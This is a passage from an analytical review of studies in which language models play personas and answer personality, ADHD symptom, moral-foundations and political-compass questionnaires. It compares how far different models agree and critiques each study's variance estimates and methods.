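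The researchers also gave the BFI to the personas built from the original answers. Averaged over all 826 personas, the five models' scores were within 0.15 points of each other on extraversion but differed by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the other four traits. The models differed as much on neuroticism, which the original questionnaire measures, as on openness, which it doesn't.

The correlations between traits also differed across models. In Claude's answers, characters who scored higher on extraversion in the EPQR-A tended to score lower on conscientiousness in the BFI, with a correlation of −0.68. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, at −0.62 and −0.44. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was close to zero and slightly positive. So a persona described only as outgoing would probably be less conscientious when played by Claude than by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such differences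 are hard to detect when the questionnaire covers only traits in the prompt.

### Seven models play adults with ADHD symptoms

The largest test across developers is the December 2025 ADHD experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. They based the low, moderate and high personas on the diagnostic criteria and wrote each description in three formats: ordinary prose using words such as "frequently" and "sometimes", a paraphrase that reordered the information, and ratings out of 7 for inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity.

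Each of the seven models played every version about 50 times and also ran about 50 times with no persona. Twenty-seven runs failed, leaving 3,473 conversations. In each one, the model wrote a first-person account of a typical working day and filled in the 12-item symptom scale (0 to 36). Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro then read the account, without seeing the persona prompt, and rated its author on the observer's version of the same scale.

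The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the self-reports and 89.5% in the observers' ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, and the prompt format for less than 1% of each. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues concluded that persona expression "generalizes across models". Their appendix gives each model's average, which shows how closely the models agreed on each persona. The last two columns are the observers' ratings.

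| Model | No persona | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate (observers) | High (observers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 16.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
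| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 16.5 |

The personas brought the models closer together. Their self-reports for the high persona spanned 5.5 points, compared with 10 without a persona. No model confused one level of symptoms with another.

The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompts describe the same kinds of symptoms as the questionnaire. It doesn't show that the models would agree about a character whose symptoms they had to infer.

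### What the 0.3% leaves out

The model's share of the variance is only 0.3% partly because the three personas' scores are so far apart, averaging about 1, 18 and 29 points. Analyzing each persona separately removes this effect. For the moderate persona, the variance of the seven models' averages is 3.4 and the variance of all the individual scores is 15.9 (the square of their standard deviation, 3.99), so the choice of model accounts for about 21% of the variance. The same calculation gives 25% for the low persona and 48% for the high one. The 0.3% figure suits a researcher who wants to tell severe symptoms from mild ones, but someone studying a single type of patient would need the larger figures.

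The 0.3% also excludes the interactions between model and persona, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues left in the residual. In the averages for the low, moderate and high personas, the model effects have a variance of about 0.5 and the interactions have a variance of about 1.9. Very little of the 1.9 is random, because each average comes from about 150 runs, so the 0.3% leaves out about four-fifths of the systematic disagreement between models. Both variances are still very small next to the variance between personas, which is about 131. On a typical persona, a model's average is about 1.5 points from the average of all seven models.

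The format of the prompt also matters more than its 0.5% share of the variance suggests. For the moderate persona, the self-reports averaged 21.1 with the prose prompt, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 15.1 with the numerical ratings. For the high persona, the numerical ratings gave the highest average, so the differences largely cancelled out when the analysis estimated a single effect for each format across all personas. For the moderate persona alone, format accounts for about 40% of the variance, roughly twice as much as the choice of model.

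The researchers call the three formats semantically equivalent, but the numerical version of the moderate persona has "mild levels" of each symptom, rated 3 out of 7, which cause only minor disruption. In the prose version, the character sometimes struggles to pay attention, misses deadlines and leaves projects unfinished. A careful reader would give the milder numerical version lower scores.

Claude scarcely responded to this difference. Its scores on the moderate persona had a standard deviation of only 0.80 across all three formats, so its averages for them can't have been more than about 2 points apart. Over all seven models, the gap between the prose and numerical versions was 6 points. Claude was the most consistent model on this persona, but partly because it gave nearly the same score to descriptions that most other models treated as different.

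### Do high baselines lead to high persona scores?

Models with higher scores in the "no persona" column generally don't score higher in the other columns, though they should tend to if their own defaults still affected their answers under a persona. Across the seven models, the correlation between baseline and persona score is 0.26 for the low persona, 0.02 for the moderate one and −0.50 for the high one. DeepSeek has by far the lowest baseline but the second-highest score on the high persona.

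The baseline carry-over, b, is 0.06 for the low persona, 0.01 for the moderate one and −0.28 for the high one, and −0.07 when all three are fitted together. DeepSeek's unusual baseline strongly affects these figures, but the combined estimate is still close to zero without it. With only seven models, however, the estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the moderate persona alone is about 0.25, so the data don't rule out a carry-over of 0.5.

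The moderate persona also moved the models' scores in different directions. It raised DeepSeek's score by almost 11 points and Llama's by 1, but lowered Claude's by 2, even though the prompt described sometimes having symptoms of ADHD. Claude's baseline was already 17.9, so a lower score could still fit that description.

It isn't clear what these baselines measure, though. A model that gave middling ratings to every item would score about 18, the midpoint of the scale, as Claude and GPT OSS did. The accounts that the models wrote without a persona showed hardly any symptoms. Observer ratings of them averaged 2.2, while the models' self-reports averaged 14.7. If the baselines partly reflect non-committal answers, there is little reason to expect them to carry over once the prompt gives the model something definite to say.

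So the remaining differences in the self-reports seem to come mainly from how each model interprets a given description. Llama reports fewer symptoms than the other models when playing the high persona, and GPT OSS reports more when playing the moderate one. Some of the differences may also come from settings such as temperature rather than from the models themselves, because the researchers ran each model at its provider's default settings.

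### What the observers saw

The models differed more in their written accounts than in their self-reports. For the moderate persona, the observers' average ratings ranged from 10.0 for Claude to 18.6 for GPT-5.1. Model choice accounted for about 54% of the variance in ratings for the moderate persona and 60% for the high persona.

Self-reports predicted these ratings only loosely. GPT OSS had the highest self-reported score for the moderate persona, but its accounts received the third-lowest rating. Across the seven models, the two measures correlated at 0.44 for the moderate persona and 0.60 for the high one.

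Differences between models may also partly persist when the models are given a persona. Models whose accounts showed more symptoms without a persona tended to show more with the high persona (correlation 0.68). For the moderate persona the correlation is only 0.13, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

Because the observers were language models, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared their ratings with those of five psychologists, who rated 20 of the accounts without knowing which persona had produced them. The average ratings of the two groups agreed closely, with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.95. But the sample was small, and the accounts came only from Claude and Gemini. Some of the three observers also gave higher ratings than others. On the high persona, Claude gave an average rating of 22.3 and GPT-5.1 gave 16.2. All three rated every model, so this difference shouldn't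 affect the comparison between models much unless an observer favoured particular writing styles.

### Eighteen turns of conversation

A second experiment tested whether the personas lasted through a conversation. Each model talked about its working day for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple follow-up questions and offered no opinions. The researchers collected self-reports and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18 of 1,370 conversations.

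The self-reports hardly changed from turn 6 to turn 18. The average for the high persona rose by 0.2 points, and the average for the moderate persona stayed the same. The models still had the persona prompt when they filled in the questionnaire, so they could have based their answers on it each time, whatever they had said in the conversation.

The conversations also partly repeat the first experiment. For the high persona, the seven models' self-reports at turn 18 correlate at 0.94 with their earlier averages. Llama and GPT-5.1 again scored lowest and DeepSeek was again near the top, which suggests that these differences between the models are stable. For the moderate persona, the correlation is only 0.40. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek each scored about 4 points lower than before, while Claude scored slightly higher and was no longer the lowest. The models' scores for the moderate persona still differed,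 but which models scored high or low depended partly on the task.

The observers, meanwhile, found that the personas weakened, and their ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The differences between models also grew, because the ratings fell much faster for some models than for others. The table shows the observers' ratings of the high persona.

| Model | Turn 6 | Turn 18 | Change |
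|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 18.7 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 18.4 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 11.8 | −4.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 | −3.1 |

By turn 18, Claude and Gemini were still playing a character with marked symptoms, while the other five models' scores had all dropped to about 12. Over the whole experiment, the choice of model accounted for 4.0% of the variance in the observers' ratings, compared with 2.6% for the single accounts. It still accounted for only 0.4% of the variance in the self-reports.

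The fall in the ratings may not be entirely due to the models losing their characters. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversations may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to come up, and that the observers may judge long texts differently from short ones. Agreement between the observers also fell, from an ICC of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. These explanations apply to every model, so they account more easily for the general decline than for GPT-5.1's ratings falling four times as much as Gemini's.

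## Experiments with moral and value questionnaires

Moral questionnaires are a harder test of agreement between models than the trait prompts, because researchers usually pair them with personas that give a job, a hobby or demographic facts but don't mention the values being measured, such as loyalty or purity. The main experiment of this kind, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measures how much each model's answers change from one persona to another. It doesn't report whether different models give the same answers for the same persona.

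### One hundred personas, thirty questions, ten repeats

Costa, Alves and Vicente released the study in November 2025 and later revised it. The revised version covers 15 models from six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4 (including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), Grok and Llama. Each model played 100 characters from PersonaHub, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. For every character, it rated each of the 30 MFQ items ten times in separate calls at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 ratings per model.

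The study summarises these ratings in two numbers. Take one persona p and one question q. The ten ratings have an average, ȳ(p,q), and a standard deviation, u(p,q). Moral robustness is the inverse of the typical standard deviation:

R = 1 / (average of u(p,q) over all personas and questions)

Moral susceptibility uses the averages instead. For each question, s(q) is the standard deviation of ȳ(p,q) across the personas, and

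S = average of s(q) over the 30 questions

If three personas average 2, 3 and 4 on a question, s(q) is 1. When a model has S = 1, its persona averages typically differ from their mean by about one point on a scale from 0 to 5. Noise adds little to S because each persona's average is taken over ten ratings.

### Robustness differs far more than susceptibility, at least on paper

Robustness varied between models by a factor of about 33, from about 3.3 to 108, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring highest. Susceptibility varied by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.66 to 1.04.

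Much of this contrast arises because robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation. A robustness of 3.3 corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.30 rating points, and a robustness of 108 to 0.009. The difference is 0.29 points, less than the 0.38 points between the highest and lowest susceptibility. In rating points, the models differ about as much in how far personas move them as in how noisy they are.

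Nine ratings of 4 and one of 3 have a standard deviation of 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure would result if 97% of its persona and question pairs produced the same rating all ten times and the rest had one rating that differed by a point. The figure at the other extreme would result if nearly every pair had one such rating.

The low temperature also makes the models' answers look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. If a model gives the rating 4 a probability of 60% and the rating 3 a probability of 40%, sampling at a temperature of 0.1 returns the 3 less than 2% of the time. A model with high robustness therefore has one rating that is clearly the most probable, but it may still choose others fairly often at a higher temperature.

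The table gives each model's baseline score for the five foundations, and then its susceptibility and robustness on the purity items alone.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Purity S | Purity R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 147 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 2.2 |
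| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.16 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
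| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.01 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 2.9 |

Without a persona, nearly every model scores much higher on care and fairness than on the other three foundations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, with exactly 2.0 for care, loyalty and authority. Identical low scores on such different subjects look more like avoiding an opinion than indifference to suffering, so I would put little weight on that row.

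### Baseline gaps are as large as the gaps between ordinary personas

The models' baseline scores differ most on purity, loyalty and, if Claude Sonnet is excluded, authority. Purity scores range from 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.5 for GPT-4.1 Nano, with a standard deviation of 0.79 across the 15 models.

Personas can move purity scores further than that. Persona 25, a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December, averaged 4.40 across the models, while persona 86, a statistician wary of misreading a data-analysis technique, averaged 1.02. The gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the baselines, though neither description mentions purity.

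But these two personas are near opposite ends of a set of 100, so the gap between them can't be fairly compared with a standard deviation. An earlier version of the study, with 18 models, lists the average scores of 14 randomly chosen personas. Their purity scores have a standard deviation of 0.66, slightly smaller than the spread of the models' baseline scores. So switching models without a persona changes the purity score about as much as switching personas does.

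The model's share of the variance here therefore depends heavily on how much of the baseline gap remains under a persona. If all of it remained (b = 1), the model effect would have a variance of about 0.79², or 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the personas. The choice of model would then account for more than half of the combined variance. If a fifth of the gap remained, it would account for about 5%. In the ADHD experiment, the personas were so far apart that the model's share would have been small in either case.

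On the purity foundation, at least, baseline scores are better described as each model's own default than as each developer's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano are 2.5 points apart, almost as far as any two models in the table. Grouping the 15 models into their six families explains about 23% of the variance in baseline purity, less than the 36% that random grouping would explain on average (5/14, the number of families minus one divided by the number of models minus one).

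### Moving equally far is not moving to the same place

Susceptibility (S) measures only how widely a model's answers spread across the personas, so the narrow range of S does not show that the models agree. Suppose model A gives the traditionalist a 5 and the statistician a 1 on a purity question, and model B does the reverse. The two models have the same susceptibility even though they give each persona opposite scores. S would also be the same if B scored every persona one point lower than A.

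Checking for agreement requires each model's score for each persona. The published tables average personas over models or models over personas, so these individual scores can't be compared from them. According to Costa, Alves and Vicente, the study's public repository holds the ratings for every persona, model and question, so someone could do the analysis without running new prompts. The data for each moral foundation would form a table of 15 models by 100 personas, with ten repeats to separate noise from the persona-by-model interaction and baselines to estimate the carry-over. The paper doesn't report that interaction, an absolute-agreement ICC or a carry-over estimate.

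The averages allow a rough estimate of how similarly the models order the personas. If the 18 models in the earlier version had reacted to personas in unrelated ways, averaging would have mostly cancelled out their reactions and left the persona averages close together. Susceptibility on purity averages 0.98 across the 15 models of the revised version. Unrelated reactions of that size would give the 18-model averages a standard deviation of at most 0.98/√18, or 0.23. The averages for the 14 random personas have a standard deviation of 0.66.

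For the averages to spread that widely, two models' purity scores would have to correlate across personas at about 0.4 or more. The true correlation is probably higher, because the calculation uses the spread of single questions, and a score averaged over six questions usually spreads less. Fourteen personas are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to rule out that these models generally give opposite answers, as A and B do in the extreme case. The correlation doesn't measure whether the models' scores are equal.

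The experiment also has some missing data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the highest purity susceptibility in the table, failed to begin its answer with a rating 1,924 times, far more than any other model. When models failed in this way, they often opened with a phrase such as "As a ..." before giving a number. The earlier version excluded nine personas because a model never produced a usable rating for at least one question. If refusals and preambles are more common for personas with strong views, dropping them would hide some disagreement, but the published counts don't show whether this is so.

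### Does post-training set one and pre-training the other?

Costa, Alves and Vicente found that model family explains 96% of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale, compared with 54% for susceptibility (p = 0.137). Larger models within a family tended to be more susceptible. The researchers infer that post-training sets robustness and pre-training sets susceptibility. This inference is natural if developers differ mainly in their post-training.

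I think the evidence supports a family effect on robustness and little else. Model family explains 96% of the variation, which is a very strong result even though random grouping would explain 36%. It comes largely from the gap between Claude and the other families, and the gap between the GPT-4 and Gemini models and the bottom three families, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama. Those three all have purity robustness between 2.2 and 3.2 and are hard to tell apart.

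However, besides post-training, a developer's models may share pre-training data, architecture and serving software, which could handle a temperature of 0.1 differently from other developers' software. Any of these could make models in the same family similarly robust. Separating their effects would require pairs of models that differ in only one respect, such as the same pre-trained model with and without post-training, but the 15 models include no such pair.

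The evidence that family doesn't affect susceptibility is weaker. With a p-value of 0.137, the data neither clearly show a family effect nor rule one out. There are only 15 models, with two in every family but one, so family would have to explain about 66% of the variance to reach the usual 5% threshold in a standard analysis of variance. The test could therefore easily miss a moderate effect. The observed figure is 54%, which is closer to that threshold than to the 36% expected by chance.

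The size trend is also inconsistent. On loyalty, authority and purity, GPT-4.1 is more susceptible than GPT-4.1 Nano, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is more susceptible than Flash Lite. But Grok 4 Fast is more susceptible than Grok 4 on all three foundations, and which of the two Claude models or the two Llama models is more susceptible depends on the foundation. Even a consistent trend couldn't be attributed to pre-training alone, because developers may post-train their small and large models differently.

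Later training can change both quantities. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which raised susceptibility by 37–112% and cut robustness by 66–88%.

### Care and fairness barely move

Susceptibility varies by moral foundation. In the earlier version of the study, average susceptibility for care and fairness was about 55–70% of the average for loyalty, authority and purity. An older experiment with different models and personas found the same split between these two groups.

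Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, tested three Claude 3 models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models. Each persona had a randomly chosen age, sex, income, education, occupation, religion, ethnic group and country. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire as 200 of these personas, then as two more sets of 200.

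To measure how little the answers varied, Lee and colleagues calculated an inertia index for each foundation:

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the ratings over the six answer options. The index is 0 if a model uses all six equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. The last column of the table shows how many answers fell on just two neighbouring options. All figures are averages over the seven models.

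| Foundation | Inertia | Answers on two neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% |
| Care | 0.46 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% |

All seven models showed more inertia on care and fairness than on the other three foundations. Models tend to score high on both even without a persona, so part of this inertia is probably a ceiling effect. The high scores also make care and fairness the least informative parts of the MFQ for comparing models.

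The paper also makes the wider claim that models keep a default set of values whatever persona they are given, but some of its evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each model's average answers correlated at about 0.99 between one set of 200 random personas and another. Averages over large random samples of people would also agree closely, even if the individuals differed strongly. When a model's values were averaged over the personas, their order had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.98 with their order when the model had no persona. This shows that the model's average priorities across random personas are close to its default ones, but its priorities under any single persona could still be very different.

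On three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Cohere's Command R+), the average score for tradition on the values questionnaire was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, on a scale from 1 to 6. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, the value closest to care and fairness, and the persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues suspect that the religion effect may partly reproduce a stereotype. If so, it could make different models' scores more similar, because models that have learned the same stereotype will apply it to the same personas.

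So how much a persona changes a model's score on a value depends heavily on how relevant the persona is to that value. A random demographic profile is much more relevant to questions about religious tradition than to questions about harming animals.

### Personas that change with the topic of conversation

In the experiments so far, the questions come straight after the persona. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) put a short conversation in between. They tested 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 series, all now old. The personas were 60 characters from Tolkien's books, such as Gandalf, and 50 real people.

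Kovač and colleagues had a second copy of the same model play a user, who opened with a topic unrelated to values: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the model answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire in character. The researchers then scored ten values for every character and checked whether the characters kept their order from topic to topic. For example, if Gandalf scored above another character on benevolence after a joke, they checked whether he still did after a chat about chess.

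A persona's value scores were often inconsistent across topics. The correlation between topics, averaged over the ten values, was highest for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. For Qwen-72B, the figures were 0.24 and 0.46. The two versions of GPT-3.5 had correlations of 0.20 and 0.15 for the fictional characters, and the Llama 2 and Phi models were even less stable.

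The study doesn't compare scores between models, but the inconsistency of each model's scores across conversations limits how strongly they can correlate with another model's. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Mixtral and Qwen-72B on the fictional characters, that limit is √(0.43 × 0.24), or about 0.32. Even if the two models had identical underlying scores for every character, giving each the questionnaire once, after different conversations, would produce a weak correlation. Averaging each model's scores over many conversations would raise the limit.

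Without a persona, the same models looked steadier. Mixtral's ranking of its own ten values correlated at 0.84 between topics. This figure isn't directly comparable with the persona figure, because it correlates values rather than characters. A model that always rates benevolence above power will score well on it even if its answers are otherwise erratic.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may hold a character through small talk much better. The 2025 robustness scores can't show whether they do, because they measure how consistently a model answers an identical prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always gave the same rating all ten times, but its answer could still change if the conversation before the question were different.

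## Experiments with the political compass

The Political Compass Test (PCT) produces two scores, so researchers can plot a model's characters as points on a map. They can also measure how far the points move when a political label is added to every character. The same label usually moves the points in the same direction across models, but by very different amounts. For one label, even the direction changed between two studies by the same research group.

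### Four small models play 200,000 characters

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B, which is derived from an earlier Mistral model. Each model took the full political compass test once as each of 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, giving 12.4 million answers per model.

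Most of the characters landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The clouds of points for Mistral, Llama and Qwen looked much alike, while Zephyr's was tighter and closer to the centre. The clouds didn't line up with the models' scores without a persona. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that personas may trigger consistent political behaviour whatever a model's starting point, which would mean a low baseline carry-over.

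The maps alone can't establish this because, as with moral susceptibility, two models can produce the same spread of scores while placing individual characters differently. The paper doesn't report how closely different models' scores for the same characters correlate. Most models also score in the left-libertarian quadrant without a persona, so finding their characters there is only weak evidence that the personas made the models' scores more alike.

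### Seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues tested the same four models and three large ones. Each model played the 200,000 characters once as described, once with a right-authoritarian label and once with a left-libertarian label. Together, the models gave more than 260 million answers.

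In the table, coverage is the share of squares in a grid over the political map that contain at least one unlabelled character. Average distance is how far the unlabelled characters are from the model's average position. The last four columns show how far each label moved the average position. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | Coverage | Average distance | Right-auth., economic | Right-auth., social | Left-lib., economic | Left-lib., social |
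|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 1.57 | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 1.52 | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 0.76 | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | 1.23 | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 1.45 | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 1.38 | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | 1.28 | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

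The large models reached more of the map than smaller models from the same family. But a square counts as covered if even one of the 200,000 characters lands in it, so coverage depends heavily on unusual characters. Average distance better reflects the typical character, and by that measure Llama 3.1 70B's characters were slightly less spread out than the 8B version's. Some of the larger Llama model's characters landed much further out, but most were close together. The larger Qwen model's characters were more spread out than the smaller model's on both measures.

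In the second study, the small Qwen model's cloud no longer resembled those of Mistral and Llama. Its average distance was about half theirs, whereas in the first study it had been 1.56, close to Mistral's 1.52.

There is better evidence that the same kinds of characters shift different models in the same direction. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the characters into 15 themes and compared each theme with a model's overall distribution. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, at both sizes, tended to place history characters to the left of their average and business characters to the right. Political characters appeared unusually often in two opposite corners, right-authoritarian and left-libertarian. Much of the difference between themes came from a few statements, such as whether land should be bought and sold. Some descriptions state the character's politics, such as "a socialist historian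 from Oxford", so the models may not have inferred all of these positions from occupations and interests.

The researchers repeated the unlabelled test with 20,000 characters from another collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA, and found the same general pattern as with PersonaHub. Most characters landed in the left-libertarian region, and the larger models reached further, although the exact distributions changed.

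### What the political labels did

The researchers added each label to the start of the description, so that "a young mother who ..." became "a right leaning authoritarian young mother who ...". The "right leaning authoritarian" label moved all seven models to the right and towards authoritarianism. The shift towards authoritarianism ranged from 1.36 points for the small Qwen model to 7.18 for Llama 3.1 70B.

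The three large models shifted by similar amounts, within 0.31 points of each other on the social axis and 0.88 on the economic axis. Two of the three are Llama models, so the evidence of agreement between developers comes only from comparing Llama with Qwen. The paper plots the models' positions but gives numbers only for the shifts, and models that shift equally keep any gap they had before the label.

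The large models also differed in how much the rest of the description affected a character's position once the label was added. With the right-authoritarian label, characters were on average about 2.3 points from the model's average position for both large Llama models and 1.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B. A researcher simulating right-wing authoritarians would get a more varied group from the Llama models.

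With the left-libertarian label, all seven models became more libertarian on the social axis. On the economic axis, the three large models and Llama 3.1 8B moved left, but Mistral, Zephyr and the small Qwen model moved right. The small Qwen model moved further right with the left-libertarian label (2.83 points) than with the right-authoritarian one (1.59).

The small models may have responded more to "libertarian" than to "left leaning". In American politics, a libertarian is usually someone who favours free markets, so a model that relied on this meaning would move right on the economic axis and towards liberty on the social axis, as these three models did. The study didn't test the two halves of the label separately, so this explanation is a guess.

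### The left-libertarian result reversed

The first study had also used both labels, on the same four small models. The table compares the left-libertarian shifts.

| Model | Economic, first study | Economic, larger study | Social, first study | Social, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 | −1.57 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 | +0.68 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 | +0.47 | −0.40 |
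| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 | −1.27 | −1.09 |

The economic shifts of all four models changed sign between the two studies. In the first study, Mistral and Zephyr followed the label on both axes, while Llama and Qwen hardly moved economically and became slightly more authoritarian. In the larger study, only Llama followed the label on both axes, so a reader looking for models that follow the label would choose different ones depending on the paper.

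The right-authoritarian shifts were more consistent. All eight shifts (four models on two axes) kept their direction, although some changed a lot in size. Llama's economic shift more than doubled, from 2.19 to 4.52, and Qwen's social shift fell from 2.44 to 1.36.

Sampling error can't explain the reversals, because each average covers 200,000 characters. The researchers also cleaned the persona descriptions before the larger study, but this can't fully explain the change. They used GPT-4.1 mini to translate or reformat 10,240 descriptions, or 5.12% of the total, and made only minor formatting changes to the rest. The economic axis is 20 points long, so a label can shift one character by at most 20 points in either direction. Even if the shift for every character with a translated or reformatted description had gone from 20 points in one direction to 20 in the other, the average shift would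 have changed by about 2 points (5.12% of 40). The average shifts for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr each changed by about 3 points.

The label also changed from "left libertarian", as the first paper gives it, to "left leaning libertarian" in the larger study. Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr all moved towards the economic right by similar amounts between the studies, which could be because "left leaning" was a weaker cue than "left". But Llama moved the other way, so the new wording could explain all four shifts only if it affected Llama differently.

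Other changes are harder to assess because the first paper doesn't print its prompt template or explain how it extracted the answers. In the larger study, the software let the models choose only from the four permitted answers and always took the most probable one. On a related political quiz called 8 Values, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the prompt significantly affected every model's scores, while the settings that control how a model picks its words did not. This makes the prompt a more likely cause than those settings. The two studies may also have used different Qwen models, because the first paper lists "Qwen-2.5-7B" without the "Instruct" that marks the post-trained version.

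To test prompt stability, the researchers in the larger study gave each model 20,000 unlabelled characters with the answer options in different orders, and then with three rewordings of the instructions. Reordering the options moved the large models' average positions by only 0.09 to 0.30 points, but rewording the instructions moved them by 0.35 to 0.85. On the researchers' stability score, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.93 with reordered options and 0.68 with reworded instructions. Both Qwen models scored 0.80 with rewording, and Mistral scored lowest, at 0.54. Rewording moved Mistral's average position by 1.57 points, which equals the typical distance between its characters and that average.

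Most of Mistral's movement was on the social axis. On the economic axis, where the reversals occurred, rewording moved the small models' averages by only 0.19 to 0.52 points, much less than the 3-point changes between the studies. But the stability test used characters without political labels, and wording could matter more for a label than for an ordinary description. Running both versions of the label through the same template would test this directly. Until then, the economic effect of the left-libertarian label on these small models is unsettled.

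### Commercial models under political personas

The main experiments used only open models, all released by early 2025. Bernardelle and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, with its reasoning turned off, on 100 PersonaHub characters. Both labels moved the model in the expected direction, and the right-authoritarian label visibly moved it further. They present this result as a plot and call it exploratory. It can show that the pattern isn't confined to open models, but it can't show how closely commercial models agree because only one was tested.

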